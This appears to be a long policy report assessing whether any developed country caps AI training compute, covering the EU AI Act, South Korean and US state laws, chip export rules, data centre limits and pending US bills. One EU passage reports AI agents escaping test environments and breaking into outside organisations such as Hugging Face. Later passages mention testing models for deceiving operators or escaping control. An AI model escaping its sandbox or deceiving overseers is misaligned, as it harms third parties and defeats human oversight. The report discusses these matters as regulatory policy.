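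The Commission could change the threshold by itself through a "delegated act", a secondary law that fills in or updates details of a statute. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then normally have three months to object, so a change adopted now would probably not take effect by 31 December.

Changing the threshold would also have little effect on the forecast. Article 51 lets the Commission move the threshold and add other ways to measure capability, but not change the rules for models above it. If the Commission cut the threshold to 10^20 FLOP, many more developers would have to send notices and run tests, but all of them could still train. Turning the threshold into a ban would require a new EU law.

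### Can the Commission stop a training run?

The strongest power in the Act is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised serious concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

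These measures are mandatory, although Article 93 calls them "requests", because another article allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses.

The Commission would probably take several steps before asking for a withdrawal. It can demand documents and information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, which both sides might prefer to a withdrawal.

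Article 93 mentions a prior evaluation only for risk-reduction measures, not for withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without one in an emergency. It would still have to show that the withdrawal was necessary, and a company about to lose the European market would very likely go to court.

The evaluation could take a while because the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July, just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

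#### Sale and training

The Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to models made available in the EU, which the guidelines define as supplied for distribution or use there in the course of business. The Commission therefore can't use it against a model that is still in training and unreleased. A developer in Texas could finish the training run and sell the model in America and Asia but not in Europe.

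Losing the European market could make a very expensive training run unprofitable, so a credible threat of withdrawal might discourage some runs. But the threat would depend on how dangerous the model seemed, and Article 93 sets no FLOP threshold, so a developer could remove the danger without reducing the training compute.

A better argument is that the Commission can limit training through its power to demand that a developer reduce a risk. Under the guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards. The duty to manage risks covers the whole lifecycle. Suppose a chatbot is already on sale in the EU and its developer keeps training it to be better at hacking. The Commission could plausibly evaluate the chatbot, find a serious risk and ask the developer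 to stop that training.

The argument is weaker for a new model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes research and development before release. This seems to conflict with a duty to notify the Commission before training ends. One way to reconcile them is that a developer who intends to sell a model in Europe must prepare for that during training, but the training itself remains lawful. It is much harder to infer a power to forbid the training run from this reading.

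The Commission may soon have to defend its reading of the Act. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. But according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

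If the Commission's view prevails, EU law would control some of what developers do with a model before release. For example, it might require a more secure testing environment. That would be an important change in the Act's reach, but it would still not cap compute.

#### Has the Commission used it?

It had not as of early December. The Commission sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

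On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Since then the Commission has mostly asked more questions. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said requests for information always come first and investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

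News reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had been calling this an investigation since October. In December the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January.

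Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available measure, including removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to become able to check developers' claims about their compute, because the toughest duties rely on companies' own declarations.

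A withdrawal in the last weeks of December is therefore possible but very unlikely. It shouldn't resolve the question as Yes, because it would stop the sale of one named model, and the developer could immediately start a larger training run.

### South Korea

Outside the EU, South Korea seems to be the only developed country with a compute threshold in national law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by government decree and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system must also meet criteria set by the science ministry.

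The developer of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The law doesn't require the developer to make the system smaller or to wait for permission.

The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation would not let it cap training, because the violation would be skipping the risk assessment. A company could correct that by doing the assessment late, and it could train at 10^27 FLOP throughout.

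The penalties are also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so none are due before the deadline. The Act fails step 3 on any reading, and on the strict reading it also fails step 6 because the government has suspended the penalties.

### California, New York and Illinois

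California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all fail step 2 because they are state laws. The California and New York laws are still worth examining because most of the largest American developers do business in both states.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It covers a developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

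Under SB 53, a large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its published safety plan. If a company wrote in its plan that it would never train above 10^27 FLOP, that voluntary limit would become enforceable, at least until the company published a new plan. But each company would decide whether to set a limit and what number to use, so this isn't a cap.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and after amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul it closely resembles the Californian law. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk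 of critical harm, but they could still have trained a model of any size and kept it in-house.

### The American order of 2023

The United States briefly had a national compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests.

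The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so the two thresholds were meant to cover roughly the same companies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Even if it had survived, it would fail step 3, because a company that filed its report could train any model it wanted. The order's main legacy for this question is the 10^26 threshold, which California, New York and South Korea later used.

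### Countries without a threshold

Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Taiwan all have companies or research institutes that work on AI, but none appears to have a compute threshold in force, let alone a cap.

- **Japan** passed an AI law in May 2025. It is mainly meant to promote the technology, and it contains no fines.
- **The United Kingdom** has no general AI law. The Labour government said in 2024 that it would put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't passed a law to do so.
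- **Canada** had a bill to regulate "high-impact" AI systems. It died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.
- **Australia** considered mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI, then decided in December 2025 to rely mostly on laws it already had.
- **Taiwan** passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. It sets out principles for the government to follow and doesn't limit training.

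Any of these five would have to start almost from scratch to adopt a cap by 31 December. The EU and South Korea could write one more quickly because they already have a legal definition of training compute and an agency that receives reports from developers. But their present laws contain no ban, so lawmakers would still have to pass one.

The table compares the main rules that are in force or about to be. The last column does not account for doubt about whether the EU counts as a country.

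| Rule | Amount | What the developer must do | Maximum fine | In force | Steps it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Write documentation, follow copyright law, summarise training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 |
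| European Commission's power to withdraw a model | None | Stop or restrict sales in the EU if the Commission asks | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Since August 2026, not yet used | 3 and 4 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry | 30 million won | Since January 2026, fines suspended | 3, and 6 on the strict reading |
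| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 | 2 and 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 | 2, 3 and 5 |

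## Do chip quotas and data centre bans amount to a cap?

Chip quotas and data centre bans do not amount to a cap. Restricting chips, land or electricity can make large training runs harder, and several developed countries have imposed such restrictions. But none of these measures forbids a developer to train a model above a stated amount of compute, so they all fail step 3 of the six-step test. They generally fail step 4 too, because they restrict hardware or buildings whether or not anyone uses them for training. The most ambitious measure, an American chip quota, would have covered about half of the world's developed countries, but the US government dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

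### The chip quotas of January 2025

In its final days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules for advanced AI chips and for the weights of some models (the numbers that a model learns in training). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, sorted the rest of the world into three tiers, which Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, describes as follows:

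- The top tier was 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They could buy as many chips as they liked.
- The middle tier was most of the world. Each country in it had a quota.
- The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS would presume that any application to send them chips should fail.

Many rich countries were in the middle tier. Only ten EU members were in the top tier, and *Not such close allies* (Brussels Signal, 2025) lists the other 17, including all of central Europe, in the middle. With Switzerland and Iceland, that makes 19 of the 37 countries that the United Nations classes as developed. Singapore and Israel, which the IMF counts as advanced, were also in the middle tier.

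BIS set the quota in "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Microsoft alone reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of that generation in 2024 (Euronews, 2025).

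The quota was less restrictive than it looks. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the quota. A company that met strict security conditions could also get its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these allowances were separate from the country's quota. Polish government sources told the press that Poland was using less than a tenth of its limit.

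#### Whose limit was it?

Even if the framework had taken full effect, no Polish law would have forbidden a developer in Warsaw to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. An exporter that shipped too many chips to Warsaw would have broken American law, but the developer could have run chips already in Poland for longer or rented a cluster in Germany, which had no quota. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expected similar moves, where a cloud company with customers in Austria might put its data centre across the border.

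Poland also didn't set the quota and couldn't have lifted it, and the European Commission objected to the whole scheme on 15 January 2025. The quota fails step 1 for Poland and the other middle-tier countries because their own governments didn't issue it.

Under the framework, American developers could still train a model of any size at home. This weakens the better argument for calling the quota a cap, which is that the framework was American law and the United States is a developed country. American companies that used the framework's blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Those limits were shares of a company's total computing power, which the framework did not limit.

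The framework did contain a FLOP threshold, but it applied to exporting trained models rather than to training them. The framework put the frontier at 10^26 FLOP, and Harithas thinks it was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind that. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with that much compute generally required a licence, with exceptions for trusted companies and destinations. A developer could train the model without this licence, and could avoid needing one for export by publishing the weights.

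#### How it ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and wouldn't enforce its requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The announcement didn't repeal the framework, though. Much like the TikTok law, it stayed on the books for another eighteen months, until a new rule removed most of it on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to the new rule, the old one "has never been enforced". So even if the quota had been a cap, it would have failed the strict reading's enforcement requirement.

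### The export controls now in force

The remaining controls are mostly about China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices in other countries. In January 2026 the United States relaxed one part of this. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began to judge applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

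Under these rules, a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips in Malaysia or Norway over the internet. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026, in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap.

Suppose a Norwegian data centre wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. Their combined TPP is about 15.8 million, above the rule's threshold of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. A supplier who knows of the plan therefore needs an American licence to send the chips to Norway. If the chips are already there when the data centre takes on the Chinese customer, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the data centre itself must get permission. Splitting the work between two linked sites doesn't avoid this, because the rule counts them together. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February,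 to get a licence.

This rule does restrict what Chinese companies can train abroad, but it isn't a cap on training. It applies to 750 H100s whether the customer trains a model on them or runs a finished chatbot, although it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It also limits computing speed without limiting total computation. At a realistic 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the customer could keep going after that. An ordinary Norwegian company could rent 50,000 chips in the same building without triggering the rule.

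BIS may not have had the power to make the rule, which matters for step 1. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data centre that challenged the rule in court would probably argue first that BIS lacked the power to make it.

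The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exception. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. Singapore is the only one of the six that the IMF counts as an advanced economy. Its developers may get fewer chips because of another country's law, as Poland's would have under the quota, but Singapore itself hasn't set any limit.

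More controls could arrive before the deadline. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying top-end American chips or renting time on them from abroad. The question should still resolve No if this passed in December, though headlines would no doubt say that America was limiting AI compute.

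### Limits on data centres

Some developed countries have restricted data centres within their borders, so the country setting the limit is also the one it applies to. They have done this mainly because of electricity and land use.

**Ireland** has had the most trouble supplying data centres with electricity. They used 22% of the country's metered supply in 2024. From about 2021 the grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin, and it expected the constraints to last until 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator published a national policy that lets new data centres connect if they have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. They must also eventually cover 80% of their yearly use with renewable electricity generated in Ireland. The policy does not limit the AI training a company can do in a data centre that meets these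 conditions.

**The Netherlands** barred new data centres that would cover more than 10 hectares and need 70 megawatts or more in February 2022, at first for nine months. It later made the restriction permanent, with exceptions in two northern municipalities that already had very large sites. This rule comes closer to passing the test than anything else in this group, because a national government issued it, it covers nearly the whole country, it is in force, and local authorities can refuse a building permit. But it fails steps 3 and 4 because it limits sites by area and power, whether they store photos or train frontier models.

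**Singapore** stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of the small country's land and power. It lifted the pause in 2022 and, after a competition, awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators in 2023. The pause did not cap training compute, because existing data centres could still train any model. It also ended too early to count towards a Yes on this question.

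The American measures are even less promising because they aren't national. Texas's August 2026 pause on grid approvals fails step 2 whatever its exact terms, since it applies to only one state. Delaying a grid connection also doesn't limit what a data centre computes once it has power, and some developers generate their own power without waiting for a connection, as xAI did with gas turbines at its Memphis site.

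Voters then decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a count cited in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Their main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A town's vote against a data centre applies only to its own land, so the company can build the same thing in the next county. A nationwide ban on new data centres, which some members of Congress have proposed, would get past step 2 but not steps 3 and 4.

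### How much training fits in a site of fixed size?

The megawatts in a building permit measure a rate, as FLOP/s does, and don't limit how long the work may go on. Suppose a developer builds a data centre just under the Dutch limit of 70 megawatts and fills it with H100s:

1. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The site therefore has room for about 50,000 of them.
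2. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at best. In a large training run it might manage 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14.
3. Together, the chips sustain 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

By coincidence, this is also about what a middle-tier country could have imported under the American quota, so the example works for both.

| Total training compute | Time needed at the site |
|---|---|
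| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 22 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (the framework's frontier) | 58 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4) | 289 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 579 days |

The developer wouldn't break the Dutch rule on any of those days. A country could also have stayed within the quota and still passed 10^26 FLOP in two months by putting all its chips into a single run.

More efficient chips loosen a power limit further. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and uses about 1.4 times the power, so the same site would be about 1.6 times as fast with B200s and could match Grok 4's total training compute in six months. A quota in TPP doesn't loosen this way. By Harithas's conversion, a quota that covers 50,000 H100s covers only about 22,000 B200s, which have the same combined speed.

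Developers can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that a training run of more than about 15 months rarely makes sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. In 15 months the H100 site would reach about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, while a run of 10^28 would take it nearly 16 years. Allowing only small data centres therefore wouldn't be a legal cap, but it could hold back a country's developers quite effectively, at least until they linked several sites together, as Google did to train its first Gemini Ultra model.

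A law could turn a hardware limit into a cap by adding a time limit. If a country banned training runs that used more than 50,000 H100s or lasted more than 100 days, no lawful run on those chips could exceed about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law should count as a cap even if it didn't state that number.

A law that limited only the number of chips in a training run would be harder to judge. It would pass step 4 because it would be about training, but on the strict reading it would fail step 3, because a developer could still reach any total by training for longer. However, the Manifold title uses the phrase "a limit on compute for AI training", and a market creator could reasonably decide that a limit on the chips used for training qualifies. No developed country appears to have passed either kind of law.

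## Which bills and draft treaties would impose a cap?

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would impose a temporary cap, forbidding anyone to train an AI system with 10^25 FLOP or more until a new federal department had written safety rules. Other American bills would restrict data centres or require safety tests, but developers could still train models of any size. Researchers and campaign groups have also proposed caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

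### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law. When Sanders's office announced the plan in early September, it presented the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their past promises to stop if their models became unsafe.

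Only the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI depends on compute, not its permanent ban on superintelligence.

#### What the pause would forbid

The House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its developer used at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations to train it. Counting integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, closes a possible loophole, because some chips can use them for part of training. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

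During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, and developers couldn't deploy unreleased ones. A developer who wanted to repeat the Llama run, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to shrink it to stay under the limit, for example by training the same 405-billion-parameter model on about 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The resulting model would very likely be worse.

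According to The Standard's account of the bill, the pause is stricter than an ordinary cap because it also forbids any modification of models already over the limit. Llama 3.1 405B is over the limit, so a hospital that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of medical guidelines would be breaking the law. The fine-tuning itself would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one forty-thousandth of the limit. The same rule could stop a developer from repairing a dangerous fault in a model that people already use.

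An exemption for repairs would solve that problem, but neither The Standard nor Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* mentions one. They don't mention exemptions for academic research or the armed forces either. Casar did tell reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. Tom's Guide also says the bill poses no immediate threat to the chatbots people use now.

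#### How the pause would end

The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, which would probably take a year or more. Congress built the Department of Homeland Security mostly from existing agencies, and absorbing most of them still took about three months after the law was signed in November 2002. The AI department would have to recruit many of its experts. Federal agencies also tend to need a year or more to write a major rule, because they normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments. People could also disagree about when the department was "fully staffed", since few agencies ever fill every post.

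Under this condition, a president who disliked the pause would prolong it by neglecting the department, so he would do better to staff it quickly with people willing to write lenient rules. If the bill gives the secretary enough freedom, the president might also get the 10^25 figure raised so far at the yearly adjustment that the pause no longer affected anyone.

#### What would replace it

Press accounts differ on how early developers would need the government's approval after the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions approval before deployment. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit a plan before development. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need authorization both to develop a qualifying model and to distribute it.

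The difference matters for this question. If the department merely received the plan, 10^25 FLOP would become a threshold like the EU's, with an extra check before release. If it could reject the plan, the law would be a licensing rule. On Tom's Guide's account, a developer who wanted to repeat the Llama run would go through these stages:

1. The law takes effect, and the run is illegal at full size.
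2. The department hires staff and writes its rules. It may also change the 10^25 figure.
3. The pause ends. The developer submits its plan, waits for authorization and trains the model at full size.
4. The developer applies again before it releases the model.

#### Penalties

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. An engineer who expected a run to end at 9 × 10^24 FLOP but overshot because of a faulty estimate would probably not count as reckless, but one who had ignored a colleague's warning might.

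A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets involved. Sanders and Casar call this the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

#### The permanent ban

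The ban on superintelligence contains no compute figure, so it would fail step 3 of the six-step test if Congress passed it without the pause. The sponsors also narrowed the ban during September. Their early summary covered systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release of 23 September, which covers AI that exceeds people across most domains. A system that only matched human lawyers, doctors and programmers would have fallen under the earlier wording but might not fall under the later one. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of their test scores.

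The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. On a press call reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar stressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This ban could apply to a deceptive model trained with 10^24 FLOP but not to a harmless one trained with 10^27, so it isn't a compute cap either.

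#### Would the pause count?

If Congress passed the bill in December and the president signed it, the question should resolve Yes on both the strict and the lenient readings. The pause is formally a moratorium, but while it lasted it would work as a cap just below 10^25 FLOP. The bill would satisfy the first four steps because it would be a national law about AI training that forbids runs of a stated size. Sanders describes the pause as immediate, so it should also be in force before the deadline. Step 6 should be met too, because federal prosecutors could bring the criminal cases before the department exists.

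The bill seems to count as a cap even though it restricts a class of AI systems and uses compute only to define the class. It would stop developers from exceeding 10^25 FLOP, which is what people mean by a limit on training compute. The case for counting it would be weaker if the definition had other conditions, such as requiring a system to be general-purpose, because a specialised model could then lawfully exceed the limit. But a cap on general-purpose models alone should still count, because it would restrain most of the largest training runs.

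Once licensing replaced the pause, the answer would change to No on the strict reading. It would also change to No on the lenient reading, unless the department refused everyone a license.

The pause would fail the strict reading if the president refused to enforce the law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban. Companies might be slower to rely on a promise not to enforce it this time, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges and a later president could order them to prosecute.

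For now the pause is only a bill, so it fails steps 1 and 5. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in the present Congress. Both versions will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to take up the pause on its first day in control.

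### Bills that would leave training legal

#### The data centre moratorium

Sanders had introduced a different moratorium in March. S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States from the day it became law, including sites already under construction. The bill quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but it would not restrict training itself.

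A site would count as an AI data centre in either of two cases:

- Its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill doesn't define. There is no minimum size.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

The 20-megawatt figure would do little to limit a training run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site of that size could power about 14,000 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly 20 days. The bill would not stop a company that already had a one-gigawatt site full of H100s from reaching 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days.

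The ban on upgrades could matter more. It would probably prevent a company from replacing its H100s with newer chips, so existing sites would stay at roughly the same speed. The largest training runs could still grow, but more slowly than they have so far.

The moratorium has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public and protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, receive no government subsidies, create union jobs and win local consent. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. If Congress also passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that might meet the federal approval condition, but the moratorium would continue until the others were met.

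The bill would also affect other countries through export controls. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the rule would probably cover Germany and Japan as well as China. It would be much stricter than the chip quotas of January 2025, which exempted close allies, but like them it would be an American limit on hardware.

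S. 4214 would fail steps 3 and 4 for the same reasons as the Dutch limit on large data centres. It might also fail step 6 because it sets no fine or prison term, though the Energy Department could inspect sites, demand documents and withhold future permits from companies that disobeyed.

#### Hawley's testing bill

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would require developers to take part in tests but wouldn't forbid them to train AI systems. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced it in September 2025. The bill includes heavy fines and a compute threshold, which Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, gives as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Energy Department could propose a different definition, which would need Congress's approval.

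Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up a programme to test advanced systems for dangers such as deceiving their operators or escaping human control. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. A company that refused, or that released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

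The bill bars a company from releasing a model until it has joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for, but the model doesn't have to pass the tests. The company could also train at 10^28 FLOP while in the programme, so the bill fails step 3.

The programme might lead to stronger measures later. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of computing power. It would also have to set out options for preventing superintelligence, which could include nationalization. But Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of this, and S. 2938 itself has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

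#### Romney's safety office

S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), used both a total amount of computing and a computing speed, but capped neither. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced it with a bipartisan group of four colleagues on 19 December 2024. It lapsed fifteen days later when that Congress ended.

The bill covered a model only if it met all of these conditions:

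- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it was general-purpose, or its designer had built it for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology, radioactive materials or cyber operations;
- people in the United States could use it.

The bill also defined a "covered data center" as a group of machines in one place with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a site would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Its owner would have had to report the site to a new safety office in the Commerce Department, but could have carried out a training run of any length there.

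Before releasing a model, a company would have tested it with an evaluation designed by the office. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the results. If it found that the company hadn't done enough about the risk of biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, it could have blocked the release, and the company could have asked for another review or appealed. The company would already have trained the model by then, so this power, like the European Commission's power to withdraw models from sale, would have limited release but not training.

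#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted as part of a larger bipartisan package, has a more conventional route to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organizations. Its obligations depend on what a system can do. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package could be ready for a vote in December. Even if the Act passed, the question should still resolve No, because the Act would not limit training.

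### The "Limits to AI Act" and bills abroad

The "Limits to AI Act" of November 2026 appears to be an advocacy group's draft rather than a bill before Congress. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) reprints an article about it by Kirsten Stade of CASSE, a group that campaigns against endless economic growth. The article links to Congress's website for the text of Sanders's data centre bill, but to CASSE's own site for the Limits to AI Act. Whatever limits the draft contains, it fails step 1 until a member of Congress introduces it.

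Outside the United States, the rules for introducing bills affect how easily legislators can propose a cap. In Britain, any member of either house can introduce a private member's bill, though few become law without the government's help. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced one in March 2025 that would create an AI authority and set principles for it to follow, but it would not limit training compute. Members of the European Parliament normally have to wait for the Commission to propose legislation.

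### Designs from outside government

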